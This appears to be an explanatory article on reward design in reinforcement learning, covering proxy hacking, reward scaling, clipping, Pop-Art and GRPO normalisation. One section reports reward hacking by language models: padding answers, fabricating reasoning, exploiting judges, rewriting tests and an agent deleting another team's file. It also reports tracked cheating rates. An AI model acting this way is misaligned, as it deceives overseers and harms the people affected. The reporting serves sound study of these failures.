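Useful unhackable proxies usually exist for a finite list of policies, as with the three rooms. Skalse and colleagues stated that they always exist if at least two of the policies have different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition that the original proof needed, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. If they do, any reward function that distinguishes between the policies ranks them either in order along the line or in reverse, so any two different rankings conflict.

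The definition does not depend on how much damage a reversal does. A proxy is hackable whether the true loss is 0.005 per attempt or 8. Skalse and colleagues call the definition arguably too strict, and suggest a version that would count a reversal only if the true loss exceeds some threshold. A hackable proxy also does not guarantee hacking, since a learning algorithm may never come across the two policies in question. Some reversals are harmless in practice. For example, a dishwashing robot's proxy would not reward it for solving climate change, which the robot might in principle do but is very unlikely to do while learning to wash dishes.

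### Experiments with the wrong weights

The theorem shows that a wrong weight nearly always leaves room for gaming, but whether agents learn to exploit it has to be tested by experiment. In an early systematic study, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine proxy rewards for four simulated tasks, trained agents on them and scored the agents by the true reward. The tasks were controlling a few automated cars in traffic, setting social-distancing rules during an epidemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes and flying a plane in the Atari game Riverraid.

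Four proxies had the right terms but the wrong weights. Another four measured the wrong quantity or left something out, and one measured the right quantity over too small an area.

| Error in the proxy | Number of proxies | True reward fell | With a sharp transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong or missing quantity | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Too small an area | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Pan and colleagues studied how these errors interact with an agent's capability, mainly by varying the size of the neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task. They also trained the game-playing agent for longer, let the cars choose their acceleration more precisely, and gave the epidemic agent better information by testing more of the population. More capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward.

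Only one of the four sets of wrong weights did harm. It penalised lane changes too little, and as the networks grew, the true reward fell suddenly at a certain size. Of the other three, one penalised acceleration too little, one underweighted health costs in the epidemic, and one underweighted smooth movement in the game.

The clearest example of a sudden change came from a traffic task in which the proxy measured the wrong quantity. The true reward depended on commute time, but the proxy used average speed. Small networks learned to let an automated car merge onto the highway, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks learned to stop the car on the ramp. The cars already on the highway outnumbered those on the ramp and no longer had to slow down, so average speed rose even though the car on the ramp stayed still. A designer who tested only small networks would not have seen this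 problem.

These results are too few to show how often wrong reward weights are harmless. Only four proxies had wrong weights, three of them listed as harmless, and the outcome depends on how wrong the weights are. The count is also doubtful. The summary lists the misweighted game reward as harmless, but when Pan and colleagues trained one agent on it for longer, the true reward rose at first and then fell. For a separate test of ways to detect bad policies, one of the researchers labelled policies as acceptable or problematic by comparing their true rewards. Among the traffic policies trained with wrong weights, 7 of 10 were problematic in the merging task and 9 of 12 in a task with a bottleneck, excluding ambiguous cases. Wrong weights may therefore have caused trouble in both traffic tasks, although the summary lists only one.

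Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 episodes for each policy they checked. The correlation was positive in all but one case, and often strongly so, but agents still gamed several of these proxies.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) came closest to replicating this work. It reused the traffic, epidemic and insulin simulators and again found that optimising a proxy could lower the true reward. But its traffic proxy also replaced commute time with average speed, so it did not retest the lane-change result. That result still seems to depend on the original experiment, which used networks that are small by current standards.

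Laidlaw and colleagues also propose a less strict definition of hacking. They start from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, and require only that the proxy correlate with the true reward in the situations that this policy encounters. Hacking occurs when an agent that optimises the proxy gets a lower true reward than the base policy. This fits how designers choose proxies. Among ordinary drivers, higher speeds go with shorter commutes, but the correlation may not hold in situations that those drivers never create, such as a car parked permanently on a ramp.

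Their remedy is to penalise the agent for spending its time in different situations from the base policy. They measure the difference with the χ² divergence, which grows steeply when an agent does something far more often than the base policy did. In all of their environments, agents trained with this kind of penalty achieved a higher true reward. The standard penalty for language models, which compares the probabilities of actions rather than the situations they lead to, was harder to tune. The designer still has to set the strength of the penalty, and in theory the right strength depends on the correlation between proxy and true reward, which is hard to measure if the true reward is unknown.

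### Faults that no rescaling cures

Better weights can fix specification gaming when the weights are the only problem, but some cases can't be fixed this way. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of several terms, and every weight has the right sign. If the unwanted behaviour does at least as well as the intended behaviour on every term, no choice of weights will give the intended behaviour a higher reward.

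In Riverraid, one proxy used by Pan and colleagues rewarded the plane for staying alive and penalised it for shooting. Some agents found a bug that stops the plane at the start of the level while the game continues. A stationary plane stays out of danger and has no need to shoot, so the programmers needed to fix the simulator, because making either reward term larger would only have made the bug more attractive.

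Omitting a term from the reward causes the same problem. One of the epidemic proxies ignored the political cost of restrictions, and agents with larger networks imposed them earlier, before the public could see many signs of infection. Reweighting health against the economy cannot supply the missing political cost. In the insulin task, the proxy measured the risk to the patient's health, while the true reward was the expected cost of treatment. Agents with larger networks reduced the risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues assumed that an emergency visit costs $1,350 and a unit of insulin $0.32, so extra insulin saves money only if preventing one visit takes fewer than about 4,200 units. An agent trained only to reduce risk is not penalised for exceeding that amount.

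Skalse and colleagues mention a similar failure involving a camera. A robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, but it moved between the object and the camera instead and earned the learned reward without grasping the object. Raising the reward for a grasp from 1 to 100 would have raised the reward for this trick by the same amount.

For language models, the weak point is often the grader. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, sort the known cases by what the model exploits. It may pad its answers because graders tend to score long ones higher, invent reasoning to go with a guessed answer, exploit the biases of the model that judges it, or rewrite the tests that check its code. They point out that graders give the same score to very different answers. If a valid proof and a fabricated one both score 1, multiplying or shifting the rewards leaves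 their scores equal. Where training includes a KL penalty, smaller rewards reduce the incentives to fabricate a proof and to find a valid one by the same amount.

Current agents still cheat, at very different rates. In December 2026, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the security company Gray Swan, listed a cheating rate of 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the rates for different models ranged from 0.8% to 62.8%. The tests count both tampering with the scorer and reaching a goal in a way that undermines that goal. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using.

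These figures do not show that badly chosen reward constants are the cause. The tests record what a finished model does, and the same deletion could result from a training reward with too small a penalty for side effects, a reward with no such penalty, or a grader that checked only how much space was free.

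## Why can the scale of rewards change what is learned?

Engineers routinely rescale rewards because doing so can determine whether a neural network learns the task, even though multiplying every reward by ten would not change what a perfect optimiser does.

The simplest learning algorithms don't have this problem. Suppose the delivery robot keeps a table with an estimated value for each action in each state. All estimates start at zero, and after each step the robot moves one of them 10% of the way towards a new target. If every reward is ten times as large, every target and every estimate is ten times as large throughout training. The action with the highest estimate stays the same in every state, so a robot that chooses actions by comparing estimates learns the same behaviour at the same speed.

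A neural network computes its estimates by passing numbers through several layers of weights, and its updates do not keep these proportions.

### One update at three scales

Take a network with only two weights. It multiplies an input of 1 by a lower weight v and then by an upper weight w, so its prediction is wv. For a target Y, the squared-error loss is ½(wv − Y)². Gradient descent with step size α changes the weights as follows:

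v ← v + α(Y − wv)w

w ← w + α(Y − wv)v

Suppose the target is 80, v is 1 and w is 60, so the prediction is 20 too low. The table shows one update with α = 0.0001 for this network and for networks that have learned equally well from smaller or larger rewards.

| Rewards multiplied by | Target | Prediction before | Change in v | Change in w | Prediction after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8 | 6 | 0.0012 | 0.0002 | 6.007 |
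| 1 | 80 | 60 | 0.12 | 0.002 | 67.2 |
| 10 | 800 | 600 | 12 | 0.02 | 7,800 |

The change in w grows in proportion to the rewards, which is appropriate because w does too. But v starts at 1 in every row, and its change grows with the square of the reward scale because it is the product of the error and w. With rewards ten times as large, the prediction jumps far past its target. With rewards a tenth of the size, the update closes less than 0.4% of the gap, compared with 36% at the original scale.

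van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, derived the general version. When the targets double, updates to the last layer double and updates to all the layers below it quadruple. This applies once the last layer has adapted to the size of the targets. At the start of training its weights are small whatever the rewards are, so only the error grows.

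A smaller step size cannot fully compensate. Dividing α by 100 would bring the change in v in the last row back to 0.12, but w would then change by only 0.0002. That is a tenth of its change in the middle row, even though w has to move ten times as far.

Many agents use an adaptive optimiser such as Adam, which cancels much of the effect of reward scale by dividing each weight's update by a running estimate of that update's usual size. In *Return-based Scaling*, Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues (2021) tested their scaling method on an agent that already used Adam, and found that the method made no meaningful difference when the network had a single set of outputs. But Adam evens out updates to the last layer too, where larger rewards require larger changes. It also does not restore the balance between rewards and an entropy bonus or KL penalty, which depends on their relative size.

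### Clipping rewards in Atari games

The problem became pressing when researchers wanted one algorithm to learn many tasks with the same settings. DQN (deep Q-network), which DeepMind presented in 2015, learned to play dozens of Atari video games from the screen image. The highest possible scores in these games range from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball, according to *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (Sullivan, Huang and colleagues, 2023). To handle this range, DQN's designers used *reward clipping*, which replaced every reward above 1 with 1 and every reward below −1 with −1.

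Clipping rewards to between −1 and 1 changes nothing in Pong, where all rewards are already in that range. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a ghost can earn 1,600 points, but after clipping it earns 1, the same as eating a pellet. Most non-zero rewards in Atari games lie outside the range, so the clipped return mostly counts scoring events, and the agent maximises how often it scores instead of how many points it scores.

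Clipping is harmless if all the non-zero rewards in a task have the same size, because it then only rescales them. Otherwise it can change the ratios between them, which can change the best policy. For the delivery robot, clipping turns both the crash and the ordinary step into a reward of −1, and the arrival into +1. Without discounting, the short route is then worth −17.5, the long route −33, standing still −50 and driving straight into an obstacle −8, so crashing immediately is the best of these policies. Dividing every reward by 100 would have made the rewards about as small as clipping does, but the short route would have remained the best.

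Schaul and colleagues point out that clipping makes some Atari games, such as Bowling and Skiing, impossible to solve. They also found that clipping gave a higher mean score over 57 games than the other scaling methods they compared, because collecting many rewards, whatever their size, is a good strategy in many of these games.

### How Pop-Art works

Van Hasselt and colleagues wanted an agent that could learn from the true rewards. Their method, Pop-Art, stands for "Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets". The network's last layer produces a normalised output n = wh + b, where h is the output of the layers below, w is a set of weights and b is a constant. The actual prediction is σn + μ, where μ and σ describe the average and spread of recent targets. Each time a new target Y arrives, the algorithm takes four steps:

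1. It updates the running averages of the targets and their squares, where β controls how quickly old targets fade: μ_new = (1 − β)μ + βY and ν_new = (1 − β)ν + βY². The new spread is σ_new = √(ν_new − μ_new²).
2. It corrects the last layer so that every prediction stays the same: w_new = (σ/σ_new)w and b_new = (σb + μ − μ_new)/σ_new.
3. It normalises the target to (Y − μ_new)/σ_new.
4. It makes an ordinary gradient update that moves n towards the normalised target.

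For example, suppose μ is 50, σ is 10, and the network's output for some state is 1, so it predicts a value of 60. If a target of 70 arrives and β is 0.2, the new average is 54 and the new spread is 12. Without the second step, the prediction for this state would jump to 12 × 1 + 54 = 66 before the network had learned anything, and predictions for all other states would shift too. The second step changes the output from 1 to 0.5, which keeps the prediction at 12 × 0.5 + 54 = 60. The network then learns from a normalised target of (70 − 54)/12, or about 1.33.

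The order of the updates matters because the first very large reward affects σ before it affects the weights. Van Hasselt and colleagues proved that a normalised target can never be further from zero than √((1 − β)/β). With β = 0.0001, this limit is just under 100, however large the reward.

They also proved that, with plain gradient descent, Pop-Art makes exactly the same predictions as an unnormalised network whose lower-layer updates are divided by σ². In the two-weight example, multiplying the rewards by ten multiplies σ² by a hundred, which would cancel the hundredfold increase in the change to v.

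In the first test, a network had to read a binary number between 0 and 1,023 and output its value, but every thousandth example was 65,535. Plain gradient descent needed a small step size to remain stable when this large number appeared, so it learned the ordinary numbers slowly. Normalising the targets without correcting the last layer allowed a step size ten times as large, but each large number then disturbed the predictions for ordinary numbers. Pop-Art, which also corrects the last layer, could use the larger step size and had much lower errors.

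### Ghosts, motherships and the true score

In their main experiment, van Hasselt and colleagues trained three versions of an improved DQN agent on 57 Atari games and measured the size of the gradients that determine the updates. With the true rewards and no normalisation, the typical gradient size varied more than a millionfold across 95% of the games, so any single step size would have been far too large for some games or far too small for others. With clipped rewards, it varied by a factor of almost 10,000, and with the true rewards and Pop-Art, it stayed roughly between 1 and 20.

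The agents also behaved differently. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent with clipped rewards did not favour ghosts over pellets, while the Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher. In Time Pilot, the Pop-Art agent learned to shoot a mothership quickly, which earned many points and took it to the next level. The agent with clipped rewards ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, a safer strategy that scored more points in the long run.

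In Time Pilot, the agent that learned from the true rewards scored lower than the one that learned from clipped rewards. Neither agent was maximising the final score, because both used a discount factor of 0.99, which van Hasselt and colleagues say made them consider only the next dozen or so seconds. The clipped rewards happened to be the better proxy for the final score in this game.

The Pop-Art agent did at least as well as the agent with clipped rewards on 32 of the 57 games. On a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human player, the median difference was 0.4 percentage points, but the mean difference was 34 points because of large gains in a few games. The agents differed both in their objective and in how they normalised their targets. Testing an agent with both clipped rewards and Pop-Art would help to separate the two effects.

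### The −1 penalties in Pitfall

Clipping did more obvious damage in Pitfall, a game in which the player explores 255 rooms for 32 treasures. Each treasure earns between 2,000 and 5,000 points, while many mistakes lose points, sometimes only one. Clipping turns a treasure into +1 and a one-point loss into −1. A route that loses one point twice on the way to a 5,000-point treasure earns 4,998 points, but its clipped return without discounting is −1, which is worse than standing still.

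Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) met this problem in the second phase of their *Go-Explore* algorithm. The first phase searches a game for high-scoring sequences of moves, and the second trains a neural network to achieve similar scores when the game includes some randomness. They report that clipping rewards made learning on Pitfall "nearly impossible". When they instead multiplied the rewards by 0.001, so that 5,000 became 5 and −1 became −0.001, the network learned to score 59,494 on average. No earlier reinforcement-learning agent had scored above zero on Pitfall without human demonstrations or a fully predictable version of the game.

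As well as scaling the rewards for Pitfall, Ecoffet and colleagues let an attempt fall up to 250 points behind the demonstration's score. The training procedure normally stopped any attempt that fell behind, so a single lost point could end an otherwise good one. They kept clipping for their other game, Montezuma's Revenge, because clipping makes it easier to use the same settings across many games. A later version of the algorithm, described in *First return, then explore* (2020), calculates a multiplier for each game from the rewards in the demonstrations, so that the values have a similar scale in every game.

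### Rescaled penalties in network defence

The effect of scale can also depend on the opponent. In *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents*, Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks (2023) trained agents to defend a simulated company network. A defender loses between 0.1 and 1 point when the attacker takes over a machine, depending on the machine's importance, and 10 points when the attacker disrupts a critical server. It also loses 1 point whenever it restores a machine, because restoring a machine interrupts its users.

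The researchers trained defenders with the original penalties and with three altered versions. One divided every penalty by 10, another multiplied every penalty by 10, and the third was uneven: it left the 0.1 penalty alone but raised 1 to 10 and 10 to 100. They trained 15 agents for each version and attacker, and scored all of them with the original penalties. One attacker, B-line, knew the network's layout and headed for the critical server. The other, Meander, explored each part of the network before moving on. Here are the average scores over 100 steps:

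| Penalties in training | Against B-line | Against Meander |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −16.0 | −17.0 |
| Divided by 10 | −15.9 | −43.7 |
| Multiplied by 10 | −16.1 | −17.2 |
| Unevenly increased | −15.7 | −42.2 |

Against B-line, both sets of larger penalties sped up learning at first, but the final scores did not differ significantly. Someone who tested only against B-line would have concluded that the uneven penalties were a small improvement, but against Meander they more than doubled the points lost.

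The two failures probably have different causes. The uneven penalties changed the task. Originally, ten losses of 0.1 carried the same total penalty as one loss of 1, but after the change it took 100 of them. An agent that neglected the smallest losses could therefore do well under the changed rewards and badly under the original ones.

Dividing every penalty by 10 keeps these ratios. Bates and colleagues suggest that the weaker signal was too small for efficient learning. But the training objective also included an entropy bonus with a weight of 0.01, and dividing the penalties by 10 has much the same effect as raising that weight to 0.1. Repeating the experiment with a weight of 0.001 would show whether the bonus was the cause. A breakdown of the two bad scores by penalty would also help, since the scores are close enough to suggest that both groups of agents neglected the same minor losses.

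### More recent tests of reward scale

The agents that Bates and colleagues trained used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. Sullivan and colleagues tested whether several techniques from another system, DreamerV3, would make PPO less sensitive to reward scale. The most effective was to have the network predict a compressed version of each return:

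symlog(x) = sign(x) ln(|x| + 1)

Symlog turns 100 into about 4.6 and 1,000,000 into about 13.8. On Atari games without reward clipping, PPO with all the techniques recovered most of the performance that ordinary PPO achieves with clipping. When rewards were clipped, the techniques made little difference overall. On simulated control tasks with returns between 0 and 1,000, symlog on its own made results slightly worse.

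Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built reward scaling into SimbaV2, a network design for controlling simulated robots. SimbaV2 divides each reward by a running estimate of how much the returns vary, or by a larger number if needed to keep the returns within a fixed range. Removing this scaling lowered the average normalised score on 57 tasks from 0.892 to 0.852. On the five MuJoCo tasks, where returns vary most, the drop was largest, from 1.617 to 1.395. The confidence intervals overlap in both comparisons, and the version without scaling had only three training runs per task, so the benefit is plausible but not firmly established. SimbaV2's many other forms of normalisation may have made the drop smaller.

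Luo (2026), in *Self-Discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, ran a more direct test in Catch, a small game in which a paddle has to catch a falling ball. The test multiplied the game's rewards by constants from 0.001 to 1,000 and scored agents on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is perfect play. With rewards multiplied by 1,000, the standard algorithm advantage actor-critic (A2C) scored 0.002, and A2C with Pop-Art scored 0.996. With the smallest multipliers, both scored close to zero. A2C's objective also contains an entropy bonus with a weight of 0.01, which is large compared with a reward of 0.001, so random play may have been close to optimal there unless Pop-Art also rescaled the policy's updates.

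Luo mainly studied Disco103, an update rule discovered by automated search that keeps a memory of its earlier updates. It scored at least 0.8 across the whole range of reward multipliers, from 0.001 to 1,000. When Luo reset the memory to zero after every update, the rule reached that level only with multipliers from 1 to 1,000. The memory seems to help the rule adapt to small rewards, but the result at the lower end of the range is uncertain because the unaltered rule averaged only 0.68 in a second set of 12 runs with rewards multiplied by 0.001.

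Luo also gave new agents a memory from training at the opposite end of the range of scales. At a scale of 0.001, these agents averaged 0.53 when the memory could keep changing and 0.02 when Luo held it fixed. A learned rule seems able to carry the wrong scale from one task to another, as Pop-Art would if someone fixed σ at the wrong value.

### Which methods keep the task the same?

Methods that put numbers into a convenient range can have very different effects on the best policy:

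| Method | Effect on the best policy |
|---|---|
| Multiply all rewards by one positive number | None |
| Normalise value targets with Pop-Art | None |
| Divide all prediction errors by one positive number | None |
| Divide rewards by a running estimate of their scale | None once the estimate settles |
| Subtract the average from every reward | Can change it if episodes vary in length |
| Predict compressed returns, as with symlog | Can change the choice if outcomes are random |
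| Clip prediction errors | Can change the choice if outcomes are random |
| Clip rewards | Can change it if the ratios between rewards change |
| Scale some rewards more than others | Can change it |

Multiplying or dividing rewards leaves the best policy unchanged only if the objective has no entropy or KL term. Pop-Art can safely subtract an average because it adds the average back before the agent uses the prediction. SimbaV2 changes the rewards themselves, so Lee and colleagues scale them without subtracting anything.

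An agent may fail to find the best policy even when rescaling the rewards leaves that policy unchanged. In the game Asterix, the score counter resets when it reaches a million, which gives the agent a reward of −1,000,000. Schaul and colleagues found that Pop-Art, which bases its scale on recent targets, then changed that scale abruptly, and the agent's performance repeatedly collapsed. Their own method, which divides prediction errors by a factor based on all the rewards and returns seen so far, remained stable. It helped most when one network learned ten sets of values, one for each combination of five discount factors with either clipped or true rewards. Without scaling, the largest errors dominated learning in the shared layers.

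A constant offset can slow learning too. In Skiing, the agent receives a large negative reward at every step, but a new network's value estimates start near zero. Schaul and colleagues found that the average estimate could take 500 million frames of play to become accurate. When they started the estimates at the average return, the agent learned faster and passed human level within 2 billion frames.

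Symlog can lead an agent to prefer the worse action, because averaging compressed returns and then undoing the compression does not give the ordinary average. If an action leads to a return of 0 or 100 with equal probability, its value is 50. A network trained with squared error on the compressed returns would estimate that value at about 9 once the compression is undone, and an agent that compares such estimates would prefer a certain return of 20 to this action. The risk is smaller in PPO, where the policy also learns from the rewards the agent actually receives.

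Clipping prediction errors, which DQN did in addition to clipping rewards, can make an agent ignore rare disasters. Suppose the delivery robot estimates the value of the short route from complete episodes, and the crash penalty is −1000, which makes the long route better. If the robot clips every error to between −1 and 1, a crash lowers the estimate no more than an error of −1 would. The estimate settles where frequent small increases from successful trips balance the rare clipped decreases from crashes. This happens at about 79.95, just below the 80 that a successful trip earns, so the robot takes the short route. If the designer divides all the rewards by 2,000, all errors are too small to be clipped once the estimates have settled, and the robot takes the long route.

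## What does normalising rewards do when language models are trained?

Pop-Art adjusts its scale gradually over a whole training run. GRPO, a popular method for training language models, computes a new scale for every prompt. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, a grader gives each answer a reward r, and the algorithm turns each reward into an *advantage*:

A = (r − μ)/σ

Here μ is the mean of the group's rewards and σ is their standard deviation, which measures how widely they spread around the mean. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. The further the advantage is from zero, the larger the change.

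Suppose the model writes four answers and one of them is right. If a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The right answer's advantage is 0.75/0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong answer's is about −0.58. If a right answer gets 100 and a wrong one gets −100, the mean is −50 and the standard deviation is 86.6. The advantages are 150/86.6 and −50/86.6, which are again about 1.73 and −0.58.

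Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by a positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged, because subtracting the mean removes the constant and dividing by the standard deviation removes the multiplier. When a group contains only two different rewards, their exact values have no effect. A developer who lowers the reward for a wrong answer from 0 to −100, hoping for a more careful model, gets the same updates as before. The balance with a KL penalty doesn't change either, because the penalty is weighed against the advantages and not the original rewards.

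If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

### Factors that a whole group shares

GRPO scales rewards separately for each prompt, so multiplying all the rewards for one prompt by the same positive number has no effect. If a developer gives 10 points for solving a hard problem and 1 point for solving an easy one, GRPO produces the same updates as if both earned 1.

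Normalising rewards can undo careful reward design. In *Shop-R1*, Zhang and colleagues give a smaller reward for correctly predicting that a shopper leaves the site than for predicting a click or a search correctly in full, so that a model cannot do well by always predicting a departure. If GRPO is used with such rewards, it normalises them within a group of answers about the same shopper's next step. Suppose half the answers in a group are completely right and the other half get the type of action wrong. The right answers then have an advantage of 1, whether the shopper left or clicked. The extra reward for clicks still separates complete answers from partly correct ones within a group.

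Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *ViRA* when they trained models to zoom into large photographs. They asked the same question about several versions of a photograph that differed in one small object, such as a smartphone, a calculator or a TV remote in a woman's hand. To discourage guessing, they multiplied the advantages for each version by a factor that grew when the model answered the other versions correctly. All answers about one version share this factor, so dividing by their standard deviation would have cancelled it. They instead divided all advantages in a training batch by the same number. In testing, the model got every version right in 63.3% of the sets, compared with 58.7% without the extra factor and 59.3% with ordinary GRPO.

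### Rewards for right, wrong and abstaining

A third reward value brings back some of the designer's control. Suppose a group contains one right answer, one abstention and two wrong answers:

| Rewards (right, abstain, wrong) | Right | Abstain | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, −1 | 1.51 | 0.30 | −0.90 |
| 10, 0, −10 | 1.51 | 0.30 | −0.90 |
| 1, 0, −3 | 1.26 | 0.70 | −0.98 |

Normalising still removes the overall scale of the rewards but keeps their relative spacing. The reward for abstaining is halfway between the rewards for wrong and right answers in the first two rows, and three quarters of the way from wrong to right in the third.

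However, normalising can change the confidence threshold that these rewards imply. Suppose the penalty for a wrong answer is 3, so the model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. On some question, it abstains in seven of its eight attempts. The group then contains only two different rewards, so normalising removes the effect of the penalty's size. The one answer has an advantage of √7, or about 2.65, if it is right, and −2.65 if it is wrong. Averaged over many such groups, training encourages the model to answer whenever it is right more than half the time, whether the penalty is 3 or 100.

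Pan and colleagues describe a different side effect in *TIAR*. To give abstaining a larger reward on hard questions, they considered setting its reward to 1 − 2p̂, where p̂ is the share of right answers among the attempts that did not abstain. In the group above, p̂ is one third, so the reward for abstaining rises from 0 to one third. This raises the group mean, and the right answer's advantage falls from 1.51 to 1.35, even though its reward has not changed. The model therefore learns less from right answers on hard questions, where they are rare.

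Their solution is to compute the advantages from the original rewards of 1, 0 and −1, then add 1 − 2p̂ to the advantage for abstaining and leave the others unchanged. The benefit in their experiments was small. Changing the reward itself lowered average accuracy from 67.07% to 66.31%, and the corrected method abstained more accurately than the unmodified rewards on 17 of 31 sets of questions. With only one training run per method, that is hard to distinguish from chance.

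### A tiny cost can count as much as a wrong answer

Suppose a model gives 12 right answers to a prompt, each worth 1 point, but one of them loses a small amount δ for being slightly too long. The mean is 1 − δ/12 and the standard deviation is δ√11/12. The long answer's advantage is therefore

(−11δ/12)/(δ√11/12) = −√11 ≈ −3.3

The δ cancels, so a penalty of 0.001 has the same effect as a penalty of 1. If one of the 12 answers had been wrong and earned 0, its advantage would also have been −3.3. A developer may have chosen 0.001 so that length would hardly matter, but in this group length alone determines the advantages GRPO computes. This happens more often as a model improves, because more groups consist entirely of right answers.

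Most implementations add a small constant ε to σ to avoid dividing by zero. This weakens the effect only when the penalty is about as small as ε. If ε is 0.000001, a penalty of 0.001 still gives an advantage of −3.3, and the advantage is halved only when the penalty falls to about 0.0000036. The constant also makes the invariance to scale approximate, since dividing all rewards by a million would make ε matter.

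*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes a similar problem in training language models to recommend items. The reward can depend on how many people named an item as a good answer. If only one recommendation in a group scores, and only one person in 40 named it, it gets the same advantage as it would if all 40 had named it. One model's training diverged with these rewards. A different model trained normally when the researchers also controlled the length of its output, so they describe this amplification of small rewards as a worst case rather than the typical outcome.

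In automated theorem proving, a secondary reward can give a correct proof a negative advantage. Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *GDEPO* that leading provers avoid this by rewarding correctness alone, so they cannot also reward shorter proofs. *GDEPO* instead uses correctness to set the sign of the advantage and lets the other rewards change only its size. A negative advantage for a correct but long proof can be appropriate, since a model that should write shorter proofs has to write fewer long ones. But a proof that is slightly too long should not usually be penalised as heavily as a false one.

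### Normalising several rewards

Developers often combine rewards for correctness, length and format, usually by adding them up and normalising the total. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on training a model to turn music into programs, notes that a high-variance reward can then dominate the total, even when the designer gave the others substantial weights.

Normalising total rewards can also hide whether an answer earned one reward or two, as Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *GDPO*. Suppose there are two rewards, each 0 or 1, and two answers in the group. If one answer earns neither reward and the other earns one, the totals are 0 and 1, and the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. (This version of σ divides by one less than the number of answers.) If the second answer earns both rewards, the totals are 0 and 2, but the advantages are still −0.71 and 0.71. They argue that earning both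 rewards should produce a stronger update than earning one.

Their method, GDPO, normalises each reward separately within the group, adds the results, and then normalises the sums across the whole batch. Before that last step, the answer that earns both rewards now has an advantage of 1.41, and the one that earns a single reward still has 0.71. They also say that GDPO would give non-zero advantages to a group of three answers that each earn exactly one of the two rewards. But the two sets of normalised rewards in that group are exact opposites and cancel out, so GDPO gives zero, as GRPO does.

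*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), which applies GDPO to image captions, notes that ordinary GRPO cannot distinguish between captions with the same total reward. With equal weights, a caption with 0.9 for accuracy and 0.5 for completeness gets the same advantage as one with 0.5 and 0.9. That is the correct result if the designer chose equal weights because the two qualities are equally valuable.

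### The weights that normalising adds

Normalising each reward separately divides it by its own standard deviation, σ, so one unit of reward counts for 1/σ, whatever the designer intended. If half the answers meet a requirement, σ is 0.5 and each point counts for twice its original value. If only 1 answer in 100 breaks the requirement, σ is about 0.1 and each point counts for about ten times its original value. The model therefore receives a heavy penalty when it breaks a rule it usually follows.

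Suppose an answer earns 1 for being right and 0.1 for being short. In a group of 12, five answers are right and short, one is right but too long, and six are wrong but short. The table shows the answers' advantages, leaving out GDPO's final batch step, which doesn't change their order.

| Answer | Add, then normalise | Normalise separately | Normalise separately, length weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
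| Right and short | 1.03 | 1.30 | 1.03 |
| Right but long | 0.83 | −2.32 | 0.67 |
| Wrong but short | −1.00 | −0.70 | −0.97 |

Under separate normalisation, the long right answer has a much lower advantage than the wrong ones. The designer had made length a tenth as important as correctness, but dividing by σ removed the 0.1. To keep it, the designer has to apply the weight after normalising, as in the last column. Both GDPO and the captioning system allow such weights. *C-MORAL* (2026) uses GDPO to train language models to modify molecules, and sets all the weights to 1 by default. This makes a typical variation in one reward as important as a typical variation in any other.

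GDPO nevertheless did well in most of Liu and colleagues' experiments. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to use software tools, and its average accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO. It used the required format in 80.7% of cases with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. They also trained models to solve mathematics problems within 4,000 tokens (word fragments). On AIME, a difficult competition, one small model was right 29.4% of the time after GDPO and 23.1% after GRPO, and it exceeded the limit less often after GDPO. GRPO was slightly more accurate in several comparisons using larger models.

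Liu and colleagues found that reducing the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect on how often a model with 7 billion parameters exceeded the length limit. On AIME, there was a clear change only when the weight was 0.25. They attribute this to the length limit being much easier to learn than the mathematics.

Giving the length reward only to right answers worked better. With GDPO, the larger model's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, although the share of its answers that exceeded the limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. The same change would correct the order in the table, because wrong answers would get no reward for being short. Under separate normalisation, the long right answer would have an advantage of 0.15 and the wrong answers −1.85.

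### Correcting for correlated rewards

*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) keeps the sum of rewards and changes only the number that divides it. The variance of a sum depends on the variance of each reward and on how the rewards vary together. In ordinary GRPO, the rewards with the largest scales dominate this variance. In the paper's example of a group of four answers and three rewards, the variance of the third reward makes up 91% of the total, although the first two rewards are almost perfectly correlated with each other.

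CorrGRPO replaces each covariance with a correlation, which always lies between −1 and 1. The advantage becomes

A = (r − μ)/(√(sum of all correlations) + ε)

where r is the total reward, and the sum counts each reward's correlation with itself, as long as that reward varies within the group. In their example, the divisor falls from 3.94 to 2.32, so every advantage in the group becomes 1.7 times as large.

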